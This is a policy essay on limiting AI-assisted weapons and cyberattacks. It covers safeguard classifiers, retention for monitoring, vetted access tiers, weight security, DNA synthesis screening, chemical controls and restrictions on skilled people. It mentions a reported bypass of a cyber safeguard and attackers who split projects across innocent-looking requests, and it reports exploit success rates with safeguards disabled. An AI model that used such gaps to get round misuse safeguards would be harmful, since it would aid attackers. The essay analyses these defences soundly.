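Monitoring can catch an attacker who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, but only if someone keeps records of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, be retained for 30 days. Customers objected, and in *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), Anthropic promised them a system that stores the data on their own cloud infrastructure. It let eligible customers go without retention until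 the system was ready. Under the new system, the customer does any human review by default. This is a reasonable concession to customers with secrets to protect, such as banks, but it makes the safeguard depend more on automatic detection and on Anthropic choosing trustworthy customers.

Safeguards often work better when users don't know the details. Anderljung and Hazell compare them to speed cameras, which lose much of their effect once drivers know where they are. But if users don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer, they may rely on that answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling the affected users. Anthropic estimated that the limits applied to about 0.03% of traffic, but it apologised and made them visible.

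### Identity checks and vetted users

A request to break into a bank's systems may be legitimate if the bank has hired the person making it, but a classifier's only input is the request, so it helps to know who is asking. A developer can check customers against lists of known scammers or sanctioned organisations, and can give people in certain professions more access than the public. These measures depend on reliable proof of identity and on customers not lending or losing their accounts. Anthropic could not reliably check even nationality in real time, so when a US directive in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, the company suspended both models for everyone.

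Since June 2026 Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs. The current pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations, with one programme for life scientists and another for cyber defenders. Scientists in the first programme can use professional biology functions, but the other restrictions still apply to them.

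With its safeguards switched off, Fable 5.1 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts in a test on an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic concludes that the safeguarded model gives the public no more help with cyber tasks than the weaker Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers triggered throughout Anthropic's tests and Opus 4.8 took over. That conclusion depends on the classifiers continuing to work, and Anthropic considers them extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get round.

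Anthropic has also tried to design restrictions that hinder attackers but not defenders. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled code, which computers run. Defenders often have the source code of the software they protect, which attackers often lack. Together with other changes, this approach reduced the average number of times Anthropic's cyber safeguards interrupted a session in its coding product by about 60%. Legitimate researchers who need to examine compiled code have to use a weaker model or apply for wider access.

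OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of the company's equivalent programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the screening around a general model for approved defenders. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out requests for advanced work, including developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the screening made almost no difference on these requests because the model still refused them. A developer that trains refusals into a model may therefore have to train another version for the people it trusts.

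Vetting is much more important for GPT-5.6-Cyber because it refuses fewer requests. Daybreak relies on identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make an account harder to steal. OpenAI also lets security companies use restricted models on behalf of their clients, so the clients benefit without having access themselves, although they depend on the company.

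OpenAI took more precautions with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged release in which a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model some days before paying customers. The launch version could review code for security but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give Daybreak Blue members access later.

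| Version | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Finding flaws in source code; basic biology and medical questions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted life scientists and cyber defenders | Professional biology or advanced cyber work, depending on the programme |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red members | Authorised security testing and exploit development |
| GPT-6 Astra, launch version | Daybreak organisations, then paying customers | Defensive tasks such as secure code review |
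| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber functions | A few testers, then Daybreak Blue members | Advanced defensive work |

These arrangements still get in the way of defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have had high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, so models can become safer and also refuse less harmless work as they get better at judging requests. But OpenAI expected the extra checks around Astra to interrupt legitimate work more than it would like, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

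### Protecting the weights

None of this screening works against someone who steals the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a thief who copied the weights of the public product would also have the restricted one.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand most operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 their highest-priority ones. The right level therefore depends on who would want the model. Level 3 might be enough to keep a model from a terrorist group, but not from a state that could use it in a weapons programme or pass it on.

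RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for Astra. Encryption helps most with copies in storage, but a developer also has to protect the weights on the many machines that run the model for customers.

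### Leaving out hazardous data

A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning something dangerous by removing hazardous material from its training data. Anderljung and Hazell give examples from image generators: OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the data for DALL-E 2, and Stability AI removed sexual content from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The equivalent for weapons would be to leave out the research most useful for making them. Unlike a classifier, this protection stays with the weights when somebody copies them, so it is one of the few methods available to a developer that wants to publish its model.

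Excluding dangerous material from a model's training data works only if the developer can identify that material and users can't put it back, and neither is certain. A user who has the missing documents can show them to the model or train it further. A capable model may also work out things that nobody taught it directly. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful skill in gene therapy. The model outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task. The model may have learned plenty of related biology, so this wasn't a test of exclusion, but the result suggests that removing material about a particular task won't reliably remove the ability to do it.

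Excluding data from training also limits the model for every user. A developer can set a classifier to let vaccine researchers through, but a model that never learned virology can't help them with it. The developer could train a second version with the missing data for vetted users, but that would cost more and create another set of weights to protect.

### Why publishing weights is a special case

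A developer can correct some of its mistakes after release if it keeps its model on a closed service. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around one of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have improved the next model but not the copies that people already had.

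Testing before release is therefore much more important for an open-weight model. Testers need to measure what the model can do without its refusals, because some users will remove them, and what it can do after further training. Anthropic also measures its closed models' dangerous abilities with safeguards off, though it runs most of the tests itself. Any test can miss something, and Anderljung and Hazell warn that people can't foresee every use of a general model. They recommend continued monitoring after release, which is difficult when people run the model on their own computers.

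Some simple arithmetic shows how much irreversibility matters. Let $p$ be the chance that testing missed a dangerous ability, $h$ the expected harm for each month that attackers can use it, and $T$ the number of months before somebody stops them or defences make the ability harmless:

$$\text{expected harm} = p \times h \times T$$

Suppose the developer of a closed model would notice and fix the problem in one month, while defences against the open version would take five years. $T$ is then 1 for the closed model and 60 for the open one, so for the expected harm to be the same, the developer of the open model would need to be 60 times less likely to have missed something. The figures are again invented, and the comparison leaves out the extra benefits of publishing, which are the main argument for it.

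### The objection from openness

Supporters of open models argue that these benefits are large. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. Anderljung and Hazell themselves warn that restricting academics' access to frontier models could reduce society's ability to understand them. Small companies can build on open models without depending on a larger competitor. Defenders can run open models on private systems, where no developer can suddenly cut off their access.

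Tiered access strengthens this objection. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on whom to add. A hospital in Kenya may need to find flaws in its software as urgently as one in Ohio, but a company and a government in another country decide whether the Kenyan hospital gets the best tool. A developer that decides who is trustworthy also has a commercial interest in who can compete with it, as the hidden limits on AI developers illustrate. And a company may still use a model internally that is too dangerous for the public, which leaves outsiders with less warning of what AI can do.

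Developers could require different amounts of safety evidence for different kinds of access: fairly little to let vetted defenders use a model, more to offer it to the public with safeguards, and much more to publish the weights. The standard would also depend on demonstrated risk. A developer could publish a model's weights immediately if the model adds nothing to what attackers already have, but would have to wait if it clearly helps with weapons. Restrictions needn't be permanent to be useful. Even if open models catch up within months, defenders could use the delay to repair software before attackers get the same abilities.

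I think this is too generous to developers if they also set the standards. A laboratory could describe any open competitor as an unacceptable risk, or its own new model as adding little to existing risks. The standards would be more credible if an independent body set them and ran the tests, and if people whom a developer denied access could appeal. Under those conditions, the case for withholding weights is strong for models that provide serious help with biological weapons, because a single mistake could be catastrophic and nobody could take the model back after its release.

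The case for restriction is less clear in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same ability to find flaws. Publishing a model's weights would help both, but perhaps not equally. An attacker may need to find only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to search a whole system and then install the repairs. Defenders with little money might therefore gain less from a free model than from free computing power.

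## The case for restricting laboratory equipment and materials

Someone who bypasses a developer's safeguards, or downloads an open-weight model, may get good instructions for making a biological or chemical weapon. They still need DNA, chemicals or equipment, which they usually have to buy from a company that can refuse to sell. Some researchers therefore want governments to focus on those purchases. The forum post on catastrophic misuse argues that a minimal strategy against AI-assisted biological weapons would start with these purchases, because controls on physical steps depend much less on whether models are open or closed, how capable they become, or how well their safeguards work.

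Many biosecurity researchers support restricting access to synthetic DNA and RNA. Monrad, Janika and Tessa call them "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint" (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). In June 2026, life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter, which describes screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed too (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

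Both industries have something to gain from this. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that screening costs AI companies very little, since the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers. Suppliers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same costs. These incentives don't make the signatories wrong, but they do make their agreement less surprising.

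### How far the control is independent of the model

If a supplier refuses to make a dangerous sequence, it doesn't matter which model the customer consulted. But the total risk can still rise as models improve, because more people may try to order one. If suppliers stop nine in ten dangerous orders and ten times as many people try, ten times as many orders will get through.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread weapons, argues that expertise, rather than materials, is the main obstacle to a biological weapon, and that a terrorist group could afford a working laboratory and an initial sample. But screening can still make a cheap input hard to obtain, because a supplier can refuse a \$100 order as easily as a much larger one.

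The essay's main example is the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but it grew a vaccine strain of anthrax in the mistaken hope that it would be lethal. The essay attributes this mistake to poor understanding, and an AI adviser might well have spotted it. The cult would then have needed to obtain a dangerous strain, which controls on materials are meant to prevent.

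### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Gammack describes the usual procedure from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company checks the requested sequence for links to pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds something worrying, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

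Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how screening developed after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. Private groups wrote screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s, and official guidance and funding conditions came later. Many suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers from those that screen.

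The United States tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA and RNA on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the change in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical "letters" of DNA), using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who violate the policy can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October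 2027.

These penalties are serious, but most of the attackers discussed in this report have no federal grant to lose. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. The policy affects them only if suppliers that want federally funded customers decide to screen all their customers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. He thinks this would make it harder for skilled people working alone to get dangerous DNA.

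The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever is buying. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and says that many leading US firms already meet such standards. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Until a bill passes, a future administration can revise the policy without asking Congress.

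The rules are looser in Europe. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in 2025 that would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026) notes that sellers would have to verify who their customers are and why they need the product. RAPS's *European Commission touts proposed Biotech Act in new staff report* shows that the Act was still a proposal in mid-2026. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024.

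NIST must write the US screening standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test suppliers by sending them trial orders, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but he points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without certain funding. Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions as well.

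### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company has to fill the order. The new US policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of the machines. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes separate health-department guidance that recommends, but doesn't require, that manufacturers check both sequences and customers. The proposed EU act would cover benchtop machines too.

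Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out, in 王's report, that the US requirement applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. If laboratories replaced a hypothetical 10% of their remaining old machines each year, 59% would still be in use after five years.

Benchtop DNA synthesizers are spreading to more countries. DNA Script, which makes one called SYNTAX, has signed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan. It advertises DNA within a few hours, without the delays of ordering from overseas. That speed helps hospitals and universities far from the main suppliers. US funding rules don't bind most buyers in those countries, although a manufacturer might find it simpler to build the same lock into every machine it sells.

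The SYNTAX machine makes short single strands of DNA, so its owner would still have a lot of work to do to make anything like a whole virus. This limitation makes such machines less worrying today than their speed might suggest, but a rule based on it would need revising if later machines could make longer sequences.

### Chemical precursors

Controls on chemical weapons are much older and are already law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds nearly every country. It lists toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) and applies stricter rules to those with fewer peaceful uses. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them to their government, and international inspectors can visit the sites. Member states must pass their own laws to bind companies and individuals. The US and UK have done so by statute, and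 EU countries have national laws alongside common EU rules on exports.

The main gap is in chemicals that industry can't do without. *AI and Cheap Weapons* contrasts chlorine, which is dangerous but produced on a massive scale, with the ingredients of nerve agents, which have little commercial value and are tightly controlled. Restricting those ingredients has almost no effect on legitimate users, but restricting chlorine in the same way would disrupt water treatment and much of the chemical industry.

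AI could weaken these controls by helping someone find an unlisted substitute for a listed ingredient, or design an agent that regulators have never seen. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so a new agent would still be illegal, but monitoring depends on lists that governments change slowly. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. In November 2019, the convention's members agreed to add that family of agents to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. If AI made new agents much easier to find, such slow updates would be of little use, and authorities would have to rely more on suppliers noticing odd purchases of ordinary chemicals.

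### Contract and automated laboratories

An attacker without a laboratory might try to hire one. Contract laboratories run experiments for paying customers, and some automated "cloud" laboratories let customers direct the instruments over the internet. These laboratories can ask customers who they are and what the work is for. They also learn more than a DNA supplier does, because they carry out the experiment and can see whether it fits the stated purpose.

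Customer checks by contract laboratories are the least developed of the four controls. The new US policy places duties on DNA suppliers and federally funded buyers, while the EU proposal covers the sale of particular products. Contract laboratories in the US, EU and UK must follow laws on dangerous pathogens, sanctions and exports, but any closer check on customers seems to be mostly the laboratory's own decision. Checking customers will become harder if AI systems start booking experiments themselves, because the laboratory will then need to know which person or organisation is behind the software.

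| Control | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders and customers | Condition of federal research funding, fully in force from October 2027; otherwise voluntary | Proposed law | Voluntary guidance |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Same funding condition, new machines only | Proposed law | Voluntary |
| Listed chemicals and precursors | Law | National laws and EU export rules | Law |
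| Customer checks by contract and automated laboratories | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |

### Sequences that AI has redesigned

Screening software mostly compares orders with known threats. Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable when AI can change a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. A Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), found that the screening software of the time did not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated tools detected on average about 97% of the redesigned sequences that the researchers thought most likely to work.

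This result is encouraging because the researchers found the weakness and largely repaired it before they published. It also limits the claim that physical controls work however capable models become, because a supplier's ability to recognise which orders to refuse depends on AI, even though its power to refuse them doesn't. The 97% is an average for the design tools of 2025, and it doesn't apply to a supplier that never installed the update. The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed sequences would have worked.

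Defenders are responding by continuing to improve the software. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If that is true, it could be particularly useful for offline benchtop machines. The US policy requires a review at least every four years, a long time given how quickly design tools change. NTI wants Congress to require a review every two years and to have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

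### Suppliers outside the rules

Because an attacker needs only one willing supplier, Monrad and colleagues have set demanding targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

Keeping secret which suppliers screen their orders makes an attacker much less likely to succeed. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order. Then 72% of suppliers would stop it, and an attacker who picked one at random would have a 28% chance of success. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would be almost certain to succeed. The US policy may make this secrecy harder to maintain, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a list of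 those suppliers would also show anyone who read it which ones weren't.

Reporting matters nearly as much. If suppliers only refused suspicious orders, an attacker who made three random attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one order filled. If the first refusal led to a report and a prompt investigation, the attacker would effectively get one attempt, and the chance would stay at 28%. The new US duty to report flagged orders to federal authorities could therefore help more than a small improvement in screening software. Reporting helps less when each order looks harmless. Esvelt and Gammack both worry about customers who divide a dangerous design into parts, because a supplier may see only one part.

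The US and its allies also can't meet the 80% target alone. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Even if every supplier elsewhere screened, coverage would be only 66%, so roughly two in five Chinese suppliers would have to screen too. ChinaTalk wants the US and Chinese governments to discuss screening in their talks on AI, since it demands little of either side. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the US could act without a treaty by making screening a condition of selling to its market, which foreign suppliers might accept to keep their American customers.

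Even if every supplier screened its orders, other routes would remain. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She supports screening as one measure among many. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural pandemics too.

### Whether slow steps leave enough time

Defenders of physical controls accept that some attackers will get past any one check. But they argue that a biological or chemical project usually takes weeks or longer and involves several purchases, so the authorities get more than one chance to notice it. DNA screening is especially useful because the supplier can hold the order while it investigates. If the authorities learned of the project only after the DNA had arrived, they would have to race the attacker.

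This reply does not apply to cyberattacks, which involve no such purchases. A visible step also helps only if someone is watching for it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Unlicensed laboratories have operated in the US until someone discovered them by accident. An attacker's materials may look just like the routine samples that laboratories send each other every day, which is a good reason to have suppliers do the check before they ship the material.

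Cheaper and smaller equipment leaves less time to intervene. If a machine finishes a job in hours, an official has no time to read a report and respond, so the refusal has to be automatic, as the US policy requires for new machines. The forum post concedes that if every step of an attack became this fast, cheap and hard to detect, much more intrusive surveillance might seem the only way to prevent it. Its author thinks this is very unlikely for the near-term attacks that worry them most.

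## The case that skilled people cannot be restricted

An attacker who has obtained the right materials still has to know how to use them. People who think that skilled people can't be restricted accept that a lack of skill stops many dangerous projects. But they think skill is scarce because the work is hard to learn, and that a government has no acceptable way to make it scarcer. Sastry and colleagues give a short version of this argument when they explain why they would regulate chips instead of people.

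### What holds AI researchers back

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed American AI researchers, mostly in June 2022, to find out whether compute was their main constraint. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET compiled email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in technical AI jobs in industry. CSET received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of the people who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

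Each respondent chose the project that they thought had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

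These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Almost every research project needs some specialised knowledge, but the compute question asked about "large amounts" of compute, so the 90% and the 52% aren't quite comparable. The budget question is fairer because it made people choose. Fewer than one in fifty of the people on the list responded, and as researchers they may overrate the importance of their profession. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *AI innovation race* notes that CSET itself warned about self-interest in the respondents' predictions.

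The survey is decent evidence that talent was the tighter limit for most American AI researchers in 2022, but not that talent limits frontier developers now. CSET found that the heaviest users of compute, who most resemble the staff of a frontier developer, were more worried about getting enough of it and more often put it first in their budgets. The survey also ended a few months before the release of ChatGPT, after which the leading companies spent far more on chips.

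CSET also did not ask about misuse. An attacker with a finished model is more likely to still need skills in biology, chemistry or computer security than in AI research, and the evidence for this comes mostly from the history of weapons programmes.

### Why skill is hard to withhold

Skill is much harder to measure than compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Even the number of people who matter is unclear. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives a range from thousands, if only the technical staff of frontier companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. Practical laboratory skill is probably even harder to assess from outside, because a degree doesn't show how good someone is at the bench.

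People also use these skills almost entirely for legitimate work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people in a country have the skills for a biological attack and ten of them would ever attempt one. A vetting system that correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or about 111 for each attacker it flagged. A false alarm from a chatbot's filter denies the user one answer, but a false alarm here could end someone's career. An error rate of 1% is also very optimistic. The CIA requires all its staff to take polygraph tests, and Scher notes that scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening.

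Skilled people can teach others, so a government that restricted everyone who currently had a skill would also have to stop other people from learning it. This is easier for tacit knowledge than for facts, because a student usually has to work beside someone experienced, often for years and in an institution that the government can identify. A university could refuse an applicant a place in a laboratory, but it would need a reason to suspect them, and most students have done nothing to justify suspicion.

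Skilled people can move across borders far more easily than a shipment of chips, because customs officers cannot inspect what a passenger knows. A country that imposes strict rules may also drive its scientists to countries with looser ones, where it can no longer watch them.

The last part of the argument concerns rights. Sastry and colleagues write that privacy and the freedoms of thought and association "rightly" limit the governance of talent, with exceptions such as student and work visas, which are already contentious. Unlike the other points, this is a claim about what governments should do. An authoritarian government might ignore it, and a democratic one might override it in a war. Anyone who says that skilled people "cannot" be restricted therefore partly means that the loss of rights would be unacceptable, and people who expect a catastrophe may accept a much greater loss.

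### How talent scores against other inputs

Sastry and colleagues score talent on the same four properties as compute, though they treat it as a secondary input:

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

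In the table, talent compares poorly with compute, but it does better than algorithms on detectability and excludability. This seems right, because a government can identify researchers by their names, employers and passports, while anyone can have a published method on their computer. Someone who saw only the table might conclude that a government should restrict researchers before trying to restrict algorithms.

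The scores therefore can't show that skilled people cannot be restricted. The table has no column for how much legitimate work a restriction would destroy or how far it would intrude on people's lives, and most of the case against restricting people rests on those harms. The scores are also for the talent used to train AI models. Laboratory skill would surely score lower on concentration, since universities in most countries teach biology.

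### Four weapons programmes

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing whether a small country could design an atomic bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a group that publishes declassified documents, has released records of this "Nth Country Experiment". The laboratory assigned two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair later left. They could use only unclassified sources. Managers isolated them from the rest of the laboratory and insisted on written communication so that experts' facial expressions couldn't give anything away.

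The physicists finished their design by 1967, after about three person-years of work. One of them, David Dobson, later recalled that a Livermore weapons designer told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. American law treats this kind of design information as secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator has never seen a classified document. It is hard to imagine a democracy restricting knowledge much more strictly, yet only a few capable people were needed to work the design out again.

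But all three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory's editor of the experiment's report doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also produced only a design. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, stresses that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the fissile material and assembling the device without dying. The Livermore report estimated that the plutonium facilities would typically cost \$60 million in 1960s prices and need several hundred people to run them. The experiment supports the claim that governments can't contain design skill, but the lack of material would still have stopped most groups.

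When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost their pay and status, and Western governments feared that they would sell their skills. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a US National Defense University bibliography on unconventional weapons, found that writers repeatedly said the dispersal of these scientists could help terrorists, although they disagreed about how much regional instability would matter. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded with the International Science and Technology Center, which began paying weapons scientists to do civilian research in 1994. The US Department of Energy ran a similar programme.

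These programmes influenced skilled people without forbidding them to do anything. The mass departure governments had feared did not happen, but nobody knows how many scientists would have left without the money. The programmes also had trouble identifying people with weapons experience. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 97 of the Energy Department's projects and found that more than half of the scientists on them claimed no such experience. A government would find it even harder to identify people with dangerous skills if it were threatening them with restrictions instead of offering them money.

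In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium-enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers back to Pakistan, where he helped build its nuclear programme. His network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Better vetting in the Netherlands might have stopped him early on, but no later rule could have removed what he had learned.

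Libya, by contrast, never got an enrichment plant working, even though it bought centrifuges, components and a weapon design from Khan's network. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya diverted and searched, which helped expose the network. No one had stopped the designs when they crossed borders years earlier. Governments had a better chance of catching the parts, because they were bulky and had to travel by ship.

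Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the closest of these cases to the kind of group that might misuse AI. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the cult's weapons programmes with the help of insiders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, describes a group with about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had begun a doctorate in virology. The programme nonetheless appears to have harmed nobody inside or outside the cult.

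Bleek attributes much of this failure to missing tacit knowledge, since the programme's head had little practical experience with bacteria. He thinks that if the cult had solved the problem that stopped it, it would probably have failed at a later one. The cult's chemical programme did kill people. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained the difference at the launch of his report by saying that biology needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", while an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. Lack of skill is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to making biological weapons than chemical ones.

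These interviews also complicate the explanation in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, which blames the cult's harmless anthrax on poor understanding. Two key members said that the people working on the project knew they had a vaccine strain and hoped to make it dangerous, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond their ability. If the members' account is true, an adviser who told the cult the strain was harmless would have told them nothing new, and they would still have needed the skill to make it dangerous.

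No government had restricted the skills of Aum's scientists. They failed because the work was hard and because, in Bleek's view, they often bungled it, so a better-organised group might get further. The risk of being traced may have hindered them more than any rule about people. They avoided the usual suppliers of microbes, apparently because they feared a purchase would lead investigators to them, and had to look for worse sources. This is a single, very unusual case, but it suggests that purchase records can make a skill shortage worse without restricting skilled people.

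### Governments that restrict people anyway

Despite these difficulties, governments do restrict skilled people. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A chip company may therefore need a licence to let a foreign engineer work on certain designs. The directive of June 2026 similarly barred foreign nationals from Fable 5. The export rules exempt permanent residents, published information and most basic research at universities.

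Such rules could slow a foreign state that wants its engineers to learn from a leading American company. They do very little to hinder a small group planning an attack, because its members may be citizens and can learn from published papers and open-weight models, which the rules don't cover.

China has reportedly tried to keep its experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that the AI company DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel. If these reports are right, a state can restrict the movements of well-known people whose employers cooperate. Such restrictions help it protect secrets and retain talent, but they wouldn't help it find an unknown person with a laptop, who may have no reason to travel.

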